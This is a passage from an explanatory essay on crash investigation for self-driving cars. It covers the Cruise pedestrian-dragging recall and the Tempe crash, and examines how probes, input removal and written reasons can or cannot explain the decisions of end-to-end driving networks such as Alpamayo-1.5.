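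Under ISO 21448, such a weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the crash involved both types. Losing track of a person who was tumbling a few feet away was a performance insufficiency. The rule that let the car move after hitting a pedestrian, without checking the pedestrian's location, was an insufficiency of specification. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) applies the standard in the same way to remotely driven cars that brake suddenly when they lose their connection. A fallback that can't safely handle foreseeable situations can count as an insufficiency of specification, even if the car carries it out perfectly.

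The map error fits this account less well. A mislabelled lane edge is wrong data, and many engineers would call it a fault. Exponent reported it as a contributing factor and still found no software faults, so its definition of a software fault must have been narrow. An investigator who reads "no faults found" in a company's report should ask whether the phrase covers maps, settings and trained models.

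The finding also doesn't settle whether the car was legally defective, because a dangerous design can be enough. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis of responsibility for AI systems, treats the car's safety architecture as fundamentally defective and cites Cruise's recall as confirmation.

### What the recall fixed

Cruise filed the recall on 2 November 2023. It covered 950 copies of the driverless software, all with the same collision detection subsystem. Cruise said the defect could make the car pull over when it should stay still after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. The remedy was an update to that subsystem. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October.

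The recall therefore addressed the dragging but not the strike. It did not mention the late braking, the lost track or the failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. Cruise did not explain how the update works, and the field for the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) reads "NR", for "not reported". The subsystem may now locate the pedestrian correctly, or it may keep the car still whenever the location is in doubt. The second would be a sound repair, but perception could go on losing track of people in the same way. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers had discussed a quick fix to help the cars detect pedestrians underneath them, and had asked whether to ground the fleet until it was ready. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided not to ground the fleet.

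The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection, but had never pointed out the dragging at the end.

NHTSA had begun with the broader question of whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian and failed. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The recall had changed only what the cars did after a collision, so the investigation ended without settling whether they were cautious enough beforehand.

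## When one network does the whole job

Investigators of the Cruise collision could trace the error from a lost track to a wrong collision type because separate modules passed each other named outputs. An end-to-end driving network can work without these intermediate outputs. It takes in sensor data, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, and returns a planned path or, in some designs, steering and braking commands.

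The term "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Training uses errors in the final path to adjust the weights of every part, including those that process the images. A system trained this way can still contain modules with readable outputs. For an investigator, the training method matters less than which readable outputs exist while the car is driving and whether the path depends on them.

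### Which companies use it

Tesla is close to the pure design. According to Understanding AI, it replaced its modular code with a single network around 2023. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modular approach had been "so much easier to debug", but that writing human values as code was very difficult. The British company Wayve also trains one model for the whole driving task, although its own diagram includes a separate "safety expert sub-system". Little is public about that sub-system.

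Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between a single network and separate modules, with three parts that the company trains together. The first turns camera, laser and radar data into objects and learned features (lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training). The second, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. The third, a decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path. A separate layer then checks each path.

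Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects pure end-to-end designs because they risk "black box failures". Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, made a similar argument in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo is criticising its competitors, but its checking layer does give an investigator a clear interface, with a proposed path as input and a verdict as output. Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too, so it may also need investigating as a learned module.

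The chip company Nvidia has released Alpamayo-1.5, a network that takes in images from four cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a one-sentence reason, and generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Outsiders can run it on their own computers, so several research groups have tested how it reaches its decisions. They used simulations and recorded drives, and their results may not hold for the networks in production cars.

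### The Tempe table without modules

Suppose Uber's car in Tempe had used a network like Alpamayo-1.5. Its log would differ from the real one as follows:

| Entry | Uber's log | Log of a single network |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | Yes | Yes |
| Herzberg's class | Yes | No |
| Herzberg's predicted path | Yes | No |
| Car's planned path | Yes | Yes |

The planned paths would still be useful. Each covers 6.4 seconds, so every plan from −5.6 seconds onwards would extend past the impact. An investigator could find the first plan that avoided Herzberg and compare its time with the deadline for a full stop, about −2.1 seconds. The investigator could also state an interface expectation for the network as a whole and judge whether its input was legal.

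That could be enough to find the network at fault, but not to explain the error. The network might have failed to detect Herzberg, treated her as a car in the next lane, or predicted that she would stop. An investigator couldn't test these explanations by counterfactual substitution, because there is no object list to correct. Shaw and colleagues left end-to-end systems out of their review of debugging partly because many existing methods rely on access to internal modules. According to *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026), engineers who no longer have interfaces between modules often debug by changing the training data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses.

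Waymo's design avoids only part of this problem. An investigator could correct the object list, but the decoder also receives learned features. If the corrected list includes a pedestrian and the features still represent an empty road, the decoder receives contradictory inputs. People can label where a pedestrian was, but they can't write the correct feature values by hand.

### Auxiliary outputs

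Many end-to-end networks can also draw the objects they detect, or the space those objects occupy. Engineers add these auxiliary outputs during training, using a combined error that *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives as:

L = L_perception + β × L_planning

Training reduces the total error L, and β sets how much the planning error counts. Training on both errors adjusts the same internal features, so learning to draw objects can improve the driving. *PRIX* (2025) describes a camera-only planner that scored 70.4 on a driving benchmark when its developers trained it on planning alone, and did better as they added detection and segmentation. The benefit can be small. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), removing the perception training from several versions of a planner lowered the best score from 89.3 to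 89.1 and the worst from 88.8 to 86.4.

These scores show that the extra training shapes the network, but not that a particular drawn object affected a particular path. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) used perception modules as teachers for six driving models, which then drove without the modules. All six models improved. According to a summary of a company talk by Merritt, Tesla's network can output objects, signs and occupied space on request, but the car doesn't use these predictions to drive.

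A network can draw a box around a pedestrian without planning a path that avoids them. Suppose a pedestrian raises one internal feature from 0 to 1. The part that draws objects multiplies this feature by 5, which is enough to produce a box, but the part that plans the path multiplies it by 0.01, so the path hardly changes. The recording would show that the network detected the pedestrian and the car kept driving.

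Auxiliary outputs are better evidence when the planner works from the features that produced them. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues studied simulated collisions of DiffusionDrive, a planner of this kind, in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026). The network had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions, so the researchers classed those as planning failures. They then retrained only the planning part on 50 generated scenes mixed with ordinary driving, and the collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%.

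However, the 95.9% figure depends on a lenient definition of detection. A vehicle counted as detected if the network found it at least half the time while it was between 5 and 35 metres away, so a detector that lost the vehicle for a crucial second could still pass. The label "planning failure" also covers wrong forecasts of the other vehicle's movement, which *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats as a separate cause. The retraining result doesn't rule out poor perception, since a better planner can compensate for it.

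### Probes

If a network has no output for pedestrians, an investigator can use a probe to look for signs of them in its internal activity. A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that learns to predict something recognisable from that activity (*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, 2025). The investigator could train one on thousands of scenes with and without a person in the road, then apply it to the frames before a crash.

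In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5 on pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. Their probe distinguished scenes with an obstacle from those without almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.998. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle, and every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead produced such paths.

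The failure persisted when the network could keep replanning as the car approached. In another test, the researchers stopped a vehicle ahead in 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid it. The car slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with a run where the other vehicle drove on, but it still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes.

A probe can therefore show that information about a hazard was present without showing that the network used it. A negative result is also inconclusive, because a linear probe may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

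Researchers test whether the information affects the path by changing the model's internal activity. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered three driving models' internal predictions about a nearby vehicle. The planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for the third. This is evidence of a causal link, but the models received vehicle positions instead of images. The researchers also read the changed plan with a second probe, so they did not show that a car would have driven differently.

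The same work suggests how probes could partly replace the missing columns of the Tempe table. In a model trained to imitate human drivers, the signal that a vehicle was about to collide became clear only in about the last second. An investigator could use such a signal to estimate when the information became available, but the estimate would be less certain than a logged detection.

Cercola and colleagues also tested whether Alpamayo-1.5 could have planned a safe path. Without changing the network's weights, they added a term to the path generator that used the obstacle's exact position to push paths away from it. The share of paths entering the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and the car avoided the stopped vehicle in all 24 scenes. The test resembles counterfactual substitution, but the added term acts directly on the path. The result therefore shows that the generator could produce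 a safe stop, but doesn't show that a better internal representation of the obstacle would have led to one.

Changing a network's internal activity can also improve driving without revealing why a crash happened. Motzkus and Bernhard broke one planner's activity into 256 features and switched off three that seemed harmful. The driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, while the original planner, without their add-on, scored 0.524. But the route progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The car had become more cautious, which would prevent many crashes whatever their cause.

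### Changing the input

An investigator can always change what goes into the network and compare the new path with the old one. Unlike an auxiliary output, this tests what the path depends on. Cercola and colleagues ran Alpamayo-1.5 on 120 recorded clips, removing one input at a time. Removing the car's speed history changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking all the cameras. On 120 other clips, which showed unusual events such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, the ratio was about 12. The cameras mattered much more for steering.

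The speed history could explain why the network drove into obstacles that it had internally registered. A car that has been moving at 10 metres per second usually continues to do so, and recorded drives contain few emergencies that would teach the network otherwise. However, blank images are unlike anything in normal driving, so the exact ratio may be a poor guide to ordinary scenes, and removing one object is a fairer test.

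Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used image-editing software to erase objects from real camera frames. An investigator could erase a pedestrian from the crash recording in the same way and rerun the network. If the planned path stays the same, the network was not responding to her, and a probe may help show whether it had registered her. If the path changes, but by too little or too late, the network was responding inadequately.

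An edit that removes a vehicle must also remove its visible traces. Manalu and colleagues discarded scenes where, for example, the red glare of a removed vehicle's tail lights remained. The investigator must also keep the random noise fixed between runs, because Alpamayo-1.5 starts each path from that noise and can produce different paths from identical inputs. The car should therefore log the random seed, the number from which the software generates the noise.

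Input tests can also rule out possible causes. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera from a planner called iPad, none of the internal features they were monitoring changed, so a dirty rear lens would be a poor explanation for that planner's errors.

### Written reasons

A sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" is useful evidence only if a different sentence would have led to a different path.

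Manalu and colleagues rewrote the written reasons that four driving models gave for their driving, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and compared the effect with that of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For Alpamayo-1.5, the most effective rewrite moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than the paraphrase did, compared with 3.28 metres when they blanked the cameras. The reason had some influence, but only 19.46% as much as the images.

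Alpamayo-1.5's reasons also described its paths poorly. When a reason mentioned left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. This measure is crude for small movements, because a car that nudges left on a road bending right still ends up to the right. But by the same measure, another model, AutoVLA, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset.

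Even that agreement doesn't show that AutoVLA's path follows from its reasons. On the same dataset, replacing its decision with one from another scene moved the path by 0.012 metres more than a paraphrase did, while deleting the text moved it by 0.450 metres. The path seems to depend more on whether text is present than on most of its content. The reason and the path may agree because the network derives both from the same images.

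Cercola and colleagues found a similar gap by turning sideways a vehicle stopped 8 metres ahead of the car. The share of reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report that swapping the reason did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path at all. They tested only one scene, so the better estimate is the small but real effect that Manalu and colleagues measured across 349 driving events.

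The way developers produce training examples may encourage a network to give plausible reasons that have little to do with its decisions. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a process in which vision-language models take a recorded manoeuvre and its scene and pick the reason that fits best. A network trained on such examples learns to justify an action convincingly. Some designs don't put their reasoning into sentences at all. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes one that reasons in proposed actions and internal codes, which leaves nothing for an investigator to read.

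### The case for joint training

Dividing the software into modules makes a crash easier to investigate, but the modules can also help cause it. In Tempe, hand-written rules discarded Herzberg's tracking history whenever the software reclassified her. A jointly trained network doesn't need to assign her to one of four classes before predicting her path, and training would penalise it for discarding useful movement history. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo also argues that the many specialised modules the industry relied on in its early days become impossible to maintain at scale.

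Rerunning a single network can be easier too. Much of the variation that Huai and colleagues found in reruns of Apollo came from the timing of messages between modules, and a single network has no such messages. An investigator who has the original images, speed history, route instruction, weights and random seed should be able to reproduce the network's path almost exactly. But the car must have stored all of these, and the usual limits of log replay still apply.

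The results from Alpamayo-1.5 weaken the argument that joint training prevents failures like the one in Tempe. Uber's software measured Herzberg's movement and then ignored it. Alpamayo-1.5 similarly encoded the obstacle but largely followed its speed history instead. Uber's engineers could find the responsible rule and change it, but nobody can point to such a rule in Alpamayo-1.5.

Waymo's mixture is the better design for investigators because engineers can compare its object list with what was on the road. Whether it also drives better is unsettled. Anguelov said there was no consensus on whether a driving system should have one component or several.

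### Can such a car record its "detected objects"?

UN Regulation No. 185 will require the DSSAD to record detected objects. A manufacturer whose car uses a single network could fill this field from an auxiliary output or from a separate detector that runs only for the recorder. Either would produce a list in the right format, but the list would mean something different from Uber's.

In a modular car, if a pedestrian is missing from the list of objects that the planner read, the planner had no pedestrian to avoid. In a single network, she may be missing from the auxiliary list even though the path was already responding to her. The opposite error is more dangerous for an investigation, because a list that includes her could suggest that perception worked and planning failed, when the network has no such division and the list never influenced the path.

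The field can still be useful if the maker declares where the list comes from and whether the path depends on it. The maker could support that declaration with tests that remove listed objects from the input and measure how often the path changes. The recorder should also save every planned path and whatever is needed to rerun the network. Without this information, an investigator can check the list against the camera images but can't tell whether the list contributed to the crash.
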